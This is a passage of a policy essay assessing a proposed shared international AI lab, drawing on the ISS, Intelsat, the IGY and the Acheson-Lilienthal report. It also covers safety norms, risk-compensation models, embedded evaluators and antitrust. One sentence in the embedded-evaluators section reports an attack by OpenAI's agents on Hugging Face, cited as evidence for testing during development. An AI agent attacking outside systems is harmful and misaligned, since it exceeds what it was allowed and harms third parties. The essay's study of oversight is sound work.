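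This dependence helped the project survive two crises. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with Russia but exempted the station. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ESA ended a joint Mars mission with Russia, yet American astronauts continued to fly on Russian spacecraft and Russian cosmonauts began flying on SpaceX spacecraft. Russia had announced in 2021 that it would leave the ISS in 2025, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

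So a shared project can continue while its members become enemies elsewhere. There is much less evidence that it makes them less hostile. The station didn't prevent either invasion, even though the two countries had shared it for more than 20 years by 2022. It did keep some engineers and officials in daily contact, which could be useful in an emergency.

### Did exclusion cause China's station?

China was never a partner in the ISS. In 2007 a vice minister said China hoped to become the seventeenth country in the project. But that same year China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Harvard International Review's *Trouble in the Stars* gives this as a main reason for American distrust.

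In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which Representative Frank Wolf had added to a spending bill. It barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company, or to host official Chinese visitors, unless a new law allowed it. Later versions allowed an activity if NASA certified to Congress at least 30 days in advance that it would not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. The ban came just as the US finished assembling the ISS, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2025).

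China launched the core of its own permanent space station, Tiangong, in April 2021. Responsible Statecraft's *Can the US start cooperating with China — in space?* (2021) attributes China's decision to build alone "almost entirely" to American efforts to exclude it. Chang's *Space Race 2031* (2024) likewise calls Tiangong a natural product of the amendment.

The dates don't fit this explanation well. *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* (Hung, 2022) points out that China had been following a long-term plan for human spaceflight since 1992. It launched a small test station, Tiangong-1, in September 2011, five months after the amendment passed, which is too little time to design and build a space station. China's leaders had already approved the permanent station in September 2010.

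This means the amendment did not start the programme, but American policy might still have had some effect. The US had kept China out of the ISS before there was a law against cooperation, and a refusal in 2007 could have influenced the decision in 2010. But the 1992 plan came before both, and before Russia was invited to join the ISS, so China already wanted to put people in orbit before there was a shared station to exclude it from.

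If China had been a member of the ISS, it would probably still have built Tiangong, though perhaps smaller or later. China was a full member of ITER and still expanded its fusion research at home. Europe and Japan joined the ISS and never built stations of their own, but they are weaker comparisons because they had smaller human spaceflight programmes and close ties to the US. Exclusion from the ISS made Tiangong more necessary to China, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason China built it.

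Excluding China had other drawbacks for the US. China can now offer places on its station to countries that might otherwise have worked only with the US, and in March 2021 it announced plans for a lunar station with Russia. The US also lost some chances to cooperate on safety. In November 2025 China delayed the return of three astronauts because debris appeared to have hit their spacecraft. According to The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*, they came home in the spacecraft that had brought the next crew, and China launched an empty replacement later that month. China handled the problem well alone, but a worse accident might have required help from the International Space Station's partners, who had had little opportunity to prepare.

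### Intelsat's clause on separate systems

Intelsat began as a near-monopoly. The US held about 60% of the votes under the 1964 agreements, and the American company Comsat managed the satellites. Members had an informal understanding that they would set up international systems only through Intelsat.

Technology soon weakened the case for a single system. Engineers had thought worldwide coverage might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which only a large group of countries could afford. In 1965 Intelsat's first satellite showed that satellites could work in a much higher orbit, where three could cover the globe. A few countries could now afford a regional system, and France led a group that wanted the right to build one.

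The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, was a compromise. It kept the aim of a single global system but allowed separate ones after a review. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, explains how the rules varied with the use of the satellite:

| Type of separate system | What a member had to do |
|---|---|
| Domestic public communications | Consult Intelsat on technical compatibility |
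| International public communications | Also avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat and protect direct links between members |
| Specialised services | Consult on technical compatibility |
| National security | Nothing |

Article XIV(d), the rule for international public communications, fell between a monopoly and free coexistence. A member had to give Intelsat the details of any other system before setting it up or using it. A board studied the likely effects, and an assembly in which each country had one vote gave its opinion within six months. The opinion was only a recommendation, and Intelsat, the US government and the companies that wanted to compete all agreed that a member could legally ignore it.

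The test was also vague. According to a legal text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, negotiators chose "significant" economic harm as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", and the agreement never defined the word. In practice, the main question was whether Intelsat would otherwise have carried the traffic. For example, if messages between Arab countries would otherwise have gone by land, an Arab satellite carrying them took no traffic from Intelsat.

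By the mid-1980s, members had taken six separate systems through the review, including European, Arab and South-East Asian ones. Intelsat found that none would cause significant harm. The clause may have worked, since planners knew they would face a review and might have avoided Intelsat's busiest routes. Members may also not have wanted to refuse a neighbour's project when they might propose one themselves. Schwartz's account fits both explanations.

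The clause had more force while the US controlled Western launches. The review was legally weak, but under the 1972 policy a negative recommendation could leave a satellite without a rocket. Ariane removed that threat by offering another way to launch, and even Intelsat became an Arianespace customer.

The US did more than any other Intelsat member to open the market. In his *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* (1984), Reagan declared that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were "required in the national interest". Five American companies had applied to run such systems. The government promised to consult Intelsat and at first kept the newcomers out of ordinary telephone traffic, but it had already said that it wouldn't be bound by a negative finding from Intelsat if it had considered the matter in good faith. PanAmSat, one of the five companies, launched its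 first satellite in June 1988 on an Ariane rocket.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Intelsat's clause on competing systems helped competition begin in an orderly way but could not limit it once the most powerful member wanted more.

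The Soviet Union responded to CERN with a shared laboratory at Dubna, and to Intelsat with Intersputnik in 1971. Forethought describes Intersputnik as tiny compared with Intelsat. The two systems were less separate than their politics suggests. For example, Algeria, an Intelsat member, got approval in 1980 to use Intersputnik for telephone and television. Intersputnik is little evidence that a shared body will provoke an equally strong rival. The Soviet Union had the rockets to compete, but most of the world's telephone traffic ran between countries that had already joined Intelsat.

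### What carries over to AI

AI developers depend on American chips much as European satellite builders once depended on American rockets. If bridge powers founded a shared lab and the US sold it chips only if it stayed out of the commercial market, the members would have the same reason to look for another supplier. They could not find one quickly, since Ariane first flew seven years after ministers agreed to build it, and Europe would probably need longer to make leading chips. American conditions could therefore keep a shared lab weak for most of a decade while giving its members a lasting reason to become independent.

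ESA's experience suggests that a shared lab provokes more reaction when it sells something. Transpace complained about Ariane's prices but not about ESA's scientific satellites. ESA could put its science and its commercial launches in separate organisations, whereas the same AI model can both do research and answer customers' questions. A lab that wanted to avoid commercial competition would have to limit who could use its models, which would leave it with less revenue to pay for the next one.

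Members would also have more to argue about if the lab adopted geographic return. ESA can order an engine in one country and a fuel tank in another. A lab can spread data collection, testing and small experiments in the same way, but its largest training runs work best on chips that are close together. The country that hosted the main cluster would get most of the spending, and the others would want something in exchange, such as guaranteed computing time.

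The mutual dependence that preserved the ISS would be hard to reproduce in an AI lab. Neither Russia nor the US could separate its half of the station and keep it working, but a member of an AI lab could leave with a copy of the model weights and immediately be almost as well off. The lab could create some dependence by splitting its computing clusters between countries or by requiring several governments to approve each training run, as in Bostrom's proposal for shared control of data centres. But this would also let one angry government halt the work, and each member would probably keep a national lab in case that happened.

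China's reasons for having national AI labs depend even less on being excluded than its reasons for having a space station. It already has dozens of AI developers, so keeping it out of a Western lab would not create a new competitor. Exclusion could still help Chinese officials argue for more money. Inviting China to join might weaken that argument, but judging by ITER, it would not persuade China to close its own labs.

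Intelsat's clause could be adapted more directly. Members of a shared lab might keep their national labs but agree to consult the other members before training a model above a certain size, so that the others could check whether it would create a serious danger. Forethought's later plan for AI uses a computing threshold in a similar way, which is much clearer than "significant harm". But a model could become dangerous without crossing the threshold, especially as algorithms improve.

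Speed would be a bigger problem. Intelsat could spend six months on a review because satellites took years to build and stayed in orbit for years afterwards. In AI, some recent estimates put the entire American lead over China at about six months. A developer that waited that long for an opinion could lose its place at the frontier, so the review would have to take weeks, and the reviewers would need to know the developer's plans well before training began.

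Satellite operators also had less reason to fear coming second. Ariane, the shuttle and private American rockets could all find customers, and Arab countries lost nothing important when Europe launched its satellites first. If AI develops similarly, with many useful models and no decisive winner, another competitor might do little more than lower prices. But if the first country to automate AI research gains a military advantage that others can't overcome, a shared lab that grew as successfully as Ariane would give the leaders a much stronger reason to hurry.

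## Whether national labs would adopt a shared lab's safety norms

Intelsat could review a member's plan for a competing satellite system but could not stop it. A shared AI lab would have even less power over OpenAI or DeepSeek, which would not have signed its treaty. Supporters hope it would influence them anyway by developing safety norms, meaning practices that developers follow although no law requires them, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. It could try to spread these norms in five ways:

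- publishing safety methods that anyone can use;
- showing that a careful lab can still build good AI;
- testing other labs' models as a neutral party;
- attracting researchers who want to work more safely, so that other labs have to compete for them;
- making its rules a condition of access to its models or chips.

### Publishing methods and setting an example

A lab in a hurry will adopt a published safety method if it takes little time or computing power and barely reduces performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that safer designs can perform worse, and recommends improving them to reduce the loss. For example, a model that reasons in a form people can read is easier to check but might be less capable. If readable reasoning reduced performance by 2%, a lab that led its rival by 10% could adopt it and stay ahead, but a lab that led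 by 1% would lose its lead. If a shared lab found a way to reduce the loss to 0.5%, both could adopt readable reasoning and stay ahead.

The method also has to work on the newest models, and Chatham House expects a public safety body would probably not control the most capable ones. But it notes that research into how models work internally may not need the latest systems. A shared lab whose models were several months behind could therefore still produce useful methods, though national labs would have to check that these methods worked on the newest models.

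A lab that trails its rivals will find it harder to set an example. If a careful lab is a year behind, its rivals can blame the delay on its caution, even if the real cause is a shortage of chips. EFAI will probably trail the leaders whatever safety rules it adopts, so its pace will be poor evidence of how much caution slows a lab down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence that rivals respond to each other's caution, since participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices. But they were competing with that opponent. OpenAI watches Anthropic closely because the two compete for the same customers, and it would have less reason to copy a lab that threatened neither its sales nor its lead.

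### Testing other labs' models

A neutral tester doesn't need a frontier model of its own. Chatham House argues that a body like CERN could broker access to leading systems because its treaty status and direct government funding would protect it from political pressure. Such a body could also supply benchmarks and auditing tools, which companies have too little commercial reason to produce.

For safety testing to influence a hurried lab, the lab would have to let the testers in and lose something if it ignored a bad result. The testers' neutrality helps mainly with getting access. Chatham House warns that even neutral testers may need to copy a model, which could harm the company's business and spread the model before anyone has tested it properly.

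Frazier uses car safety to explain how test results can change an industry. American insurers realised that safer cars would mean fewer claims, so their research institute developed crash tests and published the results. Regulators used the findings to tighten safety standards, and the next generation of cars faced harder tests. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the institute's tests on new models. They don't build cars, which weakens the objection that a lab behind the frontier would lack standing to set norms.

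But insurers had money at stake in every crash, and car buyers wanted to survive one. A company choosing an AI model has less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone, including buyers of safer models. AI labs might therefore ignore poor results until a regulator acted on them. Frazier allows for this, because he wants regulation to follow the research. In what he calls a research-regulation cycle, researchers identify risks, governments turn the findings into rules, and new funding goes to the remaining questions.

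He wants the research to be international because national bodies tend to have too little money and too narrow a purpose. His main American example is a proposed national research resource, which would cost $2.6 billion at first and almost $1 billion a year after that. Its planners also wanted it to help maintain American dominance in AI, a goal that could limit research into risks and deter foreign experts.

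Frazier nevertheless thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. He doubts governments would pool their resources as CERN's founders did, because they now see AI as a source of military and economic power. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts meet periodically to agree on what existing research shows. Such a body would cost much less than a lab, but it would depend on what companies chose to disclose. Frontier AI labs publish far fewer of their important findings than climate scientists do.

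### Competing for researchers

The "race-to-the-top" for talent that Abecassis and colleagues expect would happen only if researchers are willing to leave over safety and changing its safety practices would cost the company less than replacing them or paying them more.

Competition for talent is more likely to produce cheap safety measures than slower development. Suppose a company fears losing 20 researchers to a shared lab and would spend $5 million replacing each one, or $100 million in total. If admitting outside testers would keep them and cost $10 million, the company should admit the testers. If they would stay only if it delayed a model by a month, losing $300 million in sales, it would do better to let them go.

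Losing safety-minded staff to the shared lab could also make a company less careful. The people most willing to leave over safety are often the ones who object to risky decisions from inside, so fewer would be left to object. Chatham House has a related worry, that moving safety researchers away from leading companies would make it harder to notice risks as they arise.

### Rules as a condition of access

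A shared lab could offer its models only to developers that followed its safety rules. A developer in a hurry would agree if access saved more time than the rules added. Suppose the rules delay each release by two months. A developer nine months behind the frontier would gain six months by getting a model only three months behind, and lose two to the rules. The leader would lose two months and gain nothing, so it would refuse.

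Chips might give the shared lab more influence, because even leading developers want more of them. A European gigafactory could require outside testing of every large model trained there. Mistral might well accept that condition, but Google could avoid it by training on its own chips.

### When safer methods make labs go faster

Even if every national lab adopted a shared lab's methods, AI might not become safer. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which developers choose between safety and performance. In this model, a safety breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance, but it also makes higher performance less dangerous to pursue, so developers may use some of the improvement to build more capable systems.

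Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, calls this risk compensation in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride a little less carefully, but they are usually still safer than without one. Competition between AI developers is more dangerous because each worries that the other will use the breakthrough to get ahead. In the model, this can cancel the whole benefit.

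A simpler version shows how. Two equal labs choose performance levels p and q. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability cp, where c is the danger per unit of performance. A lab gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise, so the first lab expects:

p/(p + q) × (1 − cp)

At the equilibrium, both labs choose a performance of 1/(3c), so the chance of disaster is one third whatever the value of c. If safer methods halve the danger per unit, the labs double their performance:

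| Case | Danger per unit | Performance | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 1% | 33 | 33% |
| Safer methods, labs don't react | 0.5% | 33 | 17% |
| Safer methods, labs react | 0.5% | 67 | 33% |
| Safer methods, performance cannot exceed 50 | 0.5% | 50 | 25% |
| Old methods, loser gets half the prize if the winner avoids disaster | 1% | 20 | 20% |

If both labs agreed to keep performance at 33 after the breakthrough, each would have an expected payoff of 0.42 instead of 0.33, but either could gain by secretly going faster. The last row shows that halving the prize gap reduces the danger even with the old methods. In this example, a shared lab would do more good by guaranteeing access than by inventing safer methods.

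The complete cancellation comes from the formula chosen here, and real labs might use up only part of the safety benefit by speeding up. According to Modeling Cooperation, the outcome depends largely on how close developers are to a performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers at the boundary cannot easily go faster, so safer methods always reduce risk. Careless developers are more likely to be there already, so safety research may help most at the labs that care least about safety. Developers who have been holding back for safety have more room to speed up, and only a large improvement in safety methods is sure to make them safer overall.

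Safety research could also move the boundary by leading to new technologies, which the model does not include. A safety improvement can leave total risk higher than before, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation thinks this highly unlikely in practice. Risk compensation is worse when there is no regulation and when outsiders bear much of the harm, and both are largely true of frontier AI today. Developers are short of chips, which may keep them near the boundary for a few months at a time, but they keep buying more.

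Safety may also become more expensive as AI improves. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) represents this with a number θ, which measures how sharply the safety bought by a given amount of spending falls as performance rises. If θ is 0.5, a lab that doubles its performance gets about 71% as much safety for the same money. A shared lab would then have to keep improving its methods just to keep safety from getting worse.

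Safety work reduces risk more in Gan's model, but still less than a limit on speed does. Raising every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power would make safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. In the three-lab baseline, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common rule coordinating the labs' speed would cut it to about 4%. If that is roughly right, the main obstacle is getting labs to slow down together, and a shared lab that only published research could not make them slow down.

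### Government statements and company pledges

Governments are already promoting some of these norms without a shared lab. In September 2026 a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds.

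*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by 22 September. The US and China, the two governments with direct authority over the leading labs, had not signed, and the statement was only a call for action. But the signatories could make testing a legal condition for selling AI in their countries, which would give a developer that wanted customers in Germany or Canada a commercial reason to comply.

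The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) went further in November. It was signed by nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, which were missing from the September statement, and by nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for tests and non-sensitive results. This would provide much of what a shared lab would contribute by publishing its methods. But the companies agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so they may not have to change much. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

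The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the leading American companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits could still lower risk by improving safety work, but in his model they don't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

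### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. It cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, before the final version that outsiders usually test. A shared lab that received only finished models would miss the same kind of problem.

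The practice of embedding independent evaluators spread between direct rivals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

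OpenAI's version is weaker, though. Mowshowitz welcomes it but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under limited access rules, with the right to explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI already knew what fuller access would involve, because it had promised that access and Anthropic had started providing it. But nobody could make OpenAI keep its promise, which supports the objection that the obstacle is enforcement rather than knowledge.

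METR's first results from inside Anthropic show what such access can achieve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this disagreement, but as an outside evaluator it could not make Anthropic act on it.

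Competition limited what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic would have even more reason to be careful with a catch-up lab because, unlike METR, the lab would build frontier models, and its testers might work near the people building them. Governments that want a neutral tester should therefore set up a safety centre, or at least keep the testers separate from any team that develops frontier AI.

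An intergovernmental safety centre could still improve on the present arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, about as much as EFAI's initial funding. The centre could set the standards and pay the evaluators, so that companies did not choose and help to fund their own. If China were a member, the centre might also gain access to Chinese labs, which would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

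### Would an intergovernmental lab avoid antitrust problems?

American companies that try to agree on safety norms among themselves face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

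A shared lab would reduce this risk for safety methods. If OpenAI and Google each decide to use a test the lab has published, they don't need an agreement with each other. But the same is true of standards from a university or a national safety institute, so this advantage doesn't depend on several governments running the lab.

Agreements on speed would be harder to protect. If the companies met at the shared lab and agreed to delay their next models, a court could still treat this as a deal between competitors. The lab might not have full protection either. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that international organisations ordinarily have no more immunity than foreign governments, whose immunity generally doesn't cover commercial activity. A treaty with the US could give the lab more protection, but that wouldn't automatically extend to the companies.

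The companies would face much less legal risk if the US government ordered them all to slow down, because they would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other. A shared lab could help by recommending when to slow down and checking that everyone did. But the order would have to come from Washington for American labs and from Beijing for Chinese ones, and either government could issue it without joining a shared lab.

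## Whether a shared lab gives national programmes cover

Critics also argue that a shared lab could give its members cover, meaning that it would let a state look cooperative while it races on. This could happen in three ways:

- hiding, in which the shared work disguises national work;
- excuse, in which a government answers calls for limits by citing its membership;
- diversion, in which diplomats and campaigners put their effort into the lab and not into binding rules.

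Hiding requires deliberate deception. Diversion can happen even if everyone involved means well, so it is harder to detect.

### A scientific satellite and a spy satellite

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) is a well-documented test of whether countries can hide national programmes behind international cooperation. It was a research programme on the Earth and its atmosphere that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 with the support of 67 nations. Countries ran their own experiments and shared the results, but they had no common laboratory. The IGY is therefore better evidence of what a cooperative label can disguise than of what would happen in a lab where rivals work side by side.

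In October 1954 the organisers of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) asked governments to consider launching small satellites. The *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (U.S. National Committee for the IGY, 1955) record that American scientists approved a satellite project on 18 May 1955, with one member dissenting. They put the cost at $9.7 million, including ten rockets. They expected the rockets and fuel to raise "unavoidable security problems", but wanted other countries to be free to inspect the satellite itself and track it in flight.

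Eight days later the National Security Council approved the satellite on the basis of a secret policy paper, NSC 5520. According to NASA's introduction to the *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), by President Eisenhower's press secretary, NSC 5520 recommended launching a scientific satellite for the IGY and developing reconnaissance satellites. The scientific satellite would be too small to carry surveillance equipment, but it would be a technical step toward a larger one that could. NSC 5520 also advised against anything implying that satellites needed a country's consent to pass over it. If a harmless satellite crossed the Soviet Union without protest, the US could later claim the same right for a spy satellite.

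The US was already working on reconnaissance satellites when the White House announced a satellite in July 1955 as a contribution to the IGY. A declassified history from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, dates the Air Force's preliminary work to 1954. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting*, from 1958, the defence official Donald Quarles says that the reconnaissance programme came before the IGY satellite, and that operating spy satellites required the US to establish "the doctrine of freedom of outer space". Historians still disagree about how much this motive influenced the 1955 decision.

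The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, three years after the organisers' recommendation. Nebraska Studies, an educational history site, describes the launch as support for the IGY's research, but the rocket was a version of a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Sputnik passed over many countries, and none formally objected. A few days later, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally helped the US by establishing freedom of space.

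American military work then sped up. In January 1958 Eisenhower gave the highest priority to satellite programmes of key political, scientific, psychological or military importance. By April the defence secretary had ruled on the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite under that order, according to the U.S. State Department's *Briefing Note for the 374th NSC Meeting*. An American satellite returned its first usable film of Soviet territory in August 1960.

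So the IGY gave national programmes only limited cover. It disguised one purpose of the American satellite, but the American and Soviet missile programmes had begun without it and were public knowledge. The US also hid spy satellites without any international project, launching them from 1959 under the name Discoverer, a supposed national research programme.

Trying to look peaceful may even have slowed the US down. In 1955 it chose a new rocket, Vanguard, over an Army missile that might have reached orbit sooner, partly to keep the project's civilian character. Vanguard exploded on the launch pad in December 1957, and the Army launched the first American satellite eight weeks later.

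National AI labs have less to disguise today because American politicians and companies race openly. They would have more reason to hide their work if members of a shared lab accepted limits on it. Suppose a country hosted the shared lab's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and secretly used a fifth of them for a year. At the efficiency typical of large training runs, it would get about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. Reaching the threshold in a year would take nearly 80% of the cluster, and the lab's researchers would notice. With chips three times as fast, the country would need only 26%, which it might pass off as maintenance and failed experiments.

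### Membership as an answer to calls for limits

A shared lab is useful as an excuse only to a government under pressure to accept limits. Eisenhower faced such pressure in December 1953, when he proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The agency became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Soviet officials objected that most of the material would still go into weapons, and it did. The American stockpile grew from roughly 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. But the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on limits for seven years before the speech, so they would probably have kept building bombs without it.

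Pressure for limits on AI is growing. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) appeared on 24 November, eight days before seven governments launched EFAI. Any of the seven could now cite the lab in its reply to the UN. That would be a weak answer, because EFAI limits nobody's AI and because Finland's president and the Dutch government had themselves published a call for mandatory testing in September. If they stop pressing for testing once the lab opens, it will be more reasonable to suspect them of using the lab as an excuse.

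An excuse is more convincing when the project behind it has an impressive name. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses the Commission of appropriating terms, diluting their meaning and presenting the result as "the real deal". The article argues for a genuine CERN for AI on grounds of European technological sovereignty, not safety, but a government could just as easily describe a computing subsidy as a safety project.

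The US and China can't yet use this excuse, because they don't share an AI lab. OpenSeek, the joint lab that Goldstein and Salib propose, would give both countries that excuse.

### The 1946 case against coexistence

In the year after Hiroshima, a US committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and its panel of consultants, led by David Lilienthal, considered a similar problem, the international control of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) argues that rivalry will persist as long as nations may do dangerous atomic work themselves.

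The report's main example is a reactor that produces plutonium. If a treaty let nations run such reactors for power but forbade them to make bombs, an inspector would have to work out what the owner intended to do with the plutonium, because it is the same in either case. The report concludes that no system of inspection could provide reasonable security, and that the ban would itself encourage secret evasion.

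The report's solution is to give every "intrinsically dangerous" activity to an international authority, which would own the uranium mines and run the reactors. Nations could still do safe work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. Inspectors would no longer have to judge motives, because a country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the law whatever it planned to do with the ore. The mine alone would be a "red light" to everyone else.

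This is a strong objection to a coexistence design. If national labs may still train frontier models, the shared lab does not remove the rivalry, and a huge national training run is not a warning sign because it is legal. The argument favours a monopoly design, at least for the most dangerous work.

Some of the argument depends on the technology being a weapon. The report defines an activity as dangerous if it is, or could become, a step in producing atomic bombs. In 1946 uranium had few other important uses, so nations gave up little by agreeing not to mine it, and a secret mine was a clear sign of a violation. AI chips, however, are also used for hospital software and customer service. Nations would therefore give up far more under a ban on national frontier labs, and a large data centre would not be a clear sign that a nation was breaking the ban.

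The argument about rivalry also applies to AI, because countries compete over anything that brings wealth or military power, and AI may bring both. If the main fear is that developers will lose control of their AI, the case for taking the work away from national labs could be stronger than it was for plutonium. A peaceful reactor is dangerous only if its owner diverts the plutonium, but a lab with good intentions could still lose control of a model. Inspectors would then need to know only how capable the model was, not what the lab intended, although capability is hard to measure too.

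Later events both support and weaken the report. The US proposed a modified version of its plan to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected it, and the two countries spent four decades in the arms race it was meant to prevent. But inspection worked better than the report predicted. Most countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons have kept the promise under IAEA inspection while running their own reactors. Serious exceptions include Iraq, which hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea, which left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Coexistence with inspection has worked fairly well for countries that didn't badly want the bomb, and poorly for those that did.

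### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

Charbel Raphael Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), makes the case for diversion in a 2026 LessWrong post. He argues that the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI, a new catch-up lab, probably wouldn't do much for safety, and he expects it to be two or three generations of models behind. He thinks the versions that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic, and doubts that even Mistral would join a merger.

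He would prefer governments to agree first on red lines, things no AI developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to verify compliance. He points out that the EU passed its AI Act before officials had set every technical threshold.

The argument assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, and that a catastrophe may be only a few years away. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) defends both premises. Someone who rejects either one could reasonably support a shared lab.

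Segerie supports the premise about enforcement by citing SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety practices. The best company scores 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. The best company could therefore gain 24 points by copying others, without any new research. No company has yet shown how to earn the remaining 41 points, and some of them may need research that a shared lab could do.

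The premise about time weakens the case for Segerie's own plan as well as for the shared lab. CERN's first large accelerator started about ten years after it was proposed, but treaties are slow too. More than 14 years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the signing of the treaty that obliged most countries to accept IAEA inspections. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, a deadline they look certain to miss.

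An inspectorate would have its own failures. A study in Lawfare examines how the IAEA and the equivalent body for chemical weapons responded to challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that plans for a similar AI body must account for the difficulties they met. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks such a body would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI, even if it could inspect the largest data centres. Segerie now doubts that a global standards body would have enough power over both China and the US, and thinks a simple pause based on computing power would be easier to enforce.

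Segerie also co-wrote the blueprint for a bridge-power lab by Abecassis and colleagues, a memo with 29 authors published in November 2025. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, was affiliated with CeSIA too. Segerie's objection is compatible with the blueprint, which recommends a lab mainly for sovereignty, growth and national security. A lab could be good for all three while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. Segerie may also have changed his mind, or may never have agreed with every part of a memo with so many authors. Either way, his role in the blueprint makes it hard to dismiss his objection as hostility to shared labs in general.

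### Does the lab compete with binding rules?

Diverting money and attention to a shared lab is a problem only if it makes binding rules less likely. Ministers' attention is probably a tighter constraint than money, since negotiating a treaty costs far less than training frontier models. A minister who has just launched a lab may feel that the AI problem is in hand, and the experts who could draft a treaty may spend the year debating the lab's location.

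Even a small effect on the chance of a treaty could outweigh the lab's direct benefits:

change in risk = lab's direct effect − change in chance of agreement × risk that the agreement would remove

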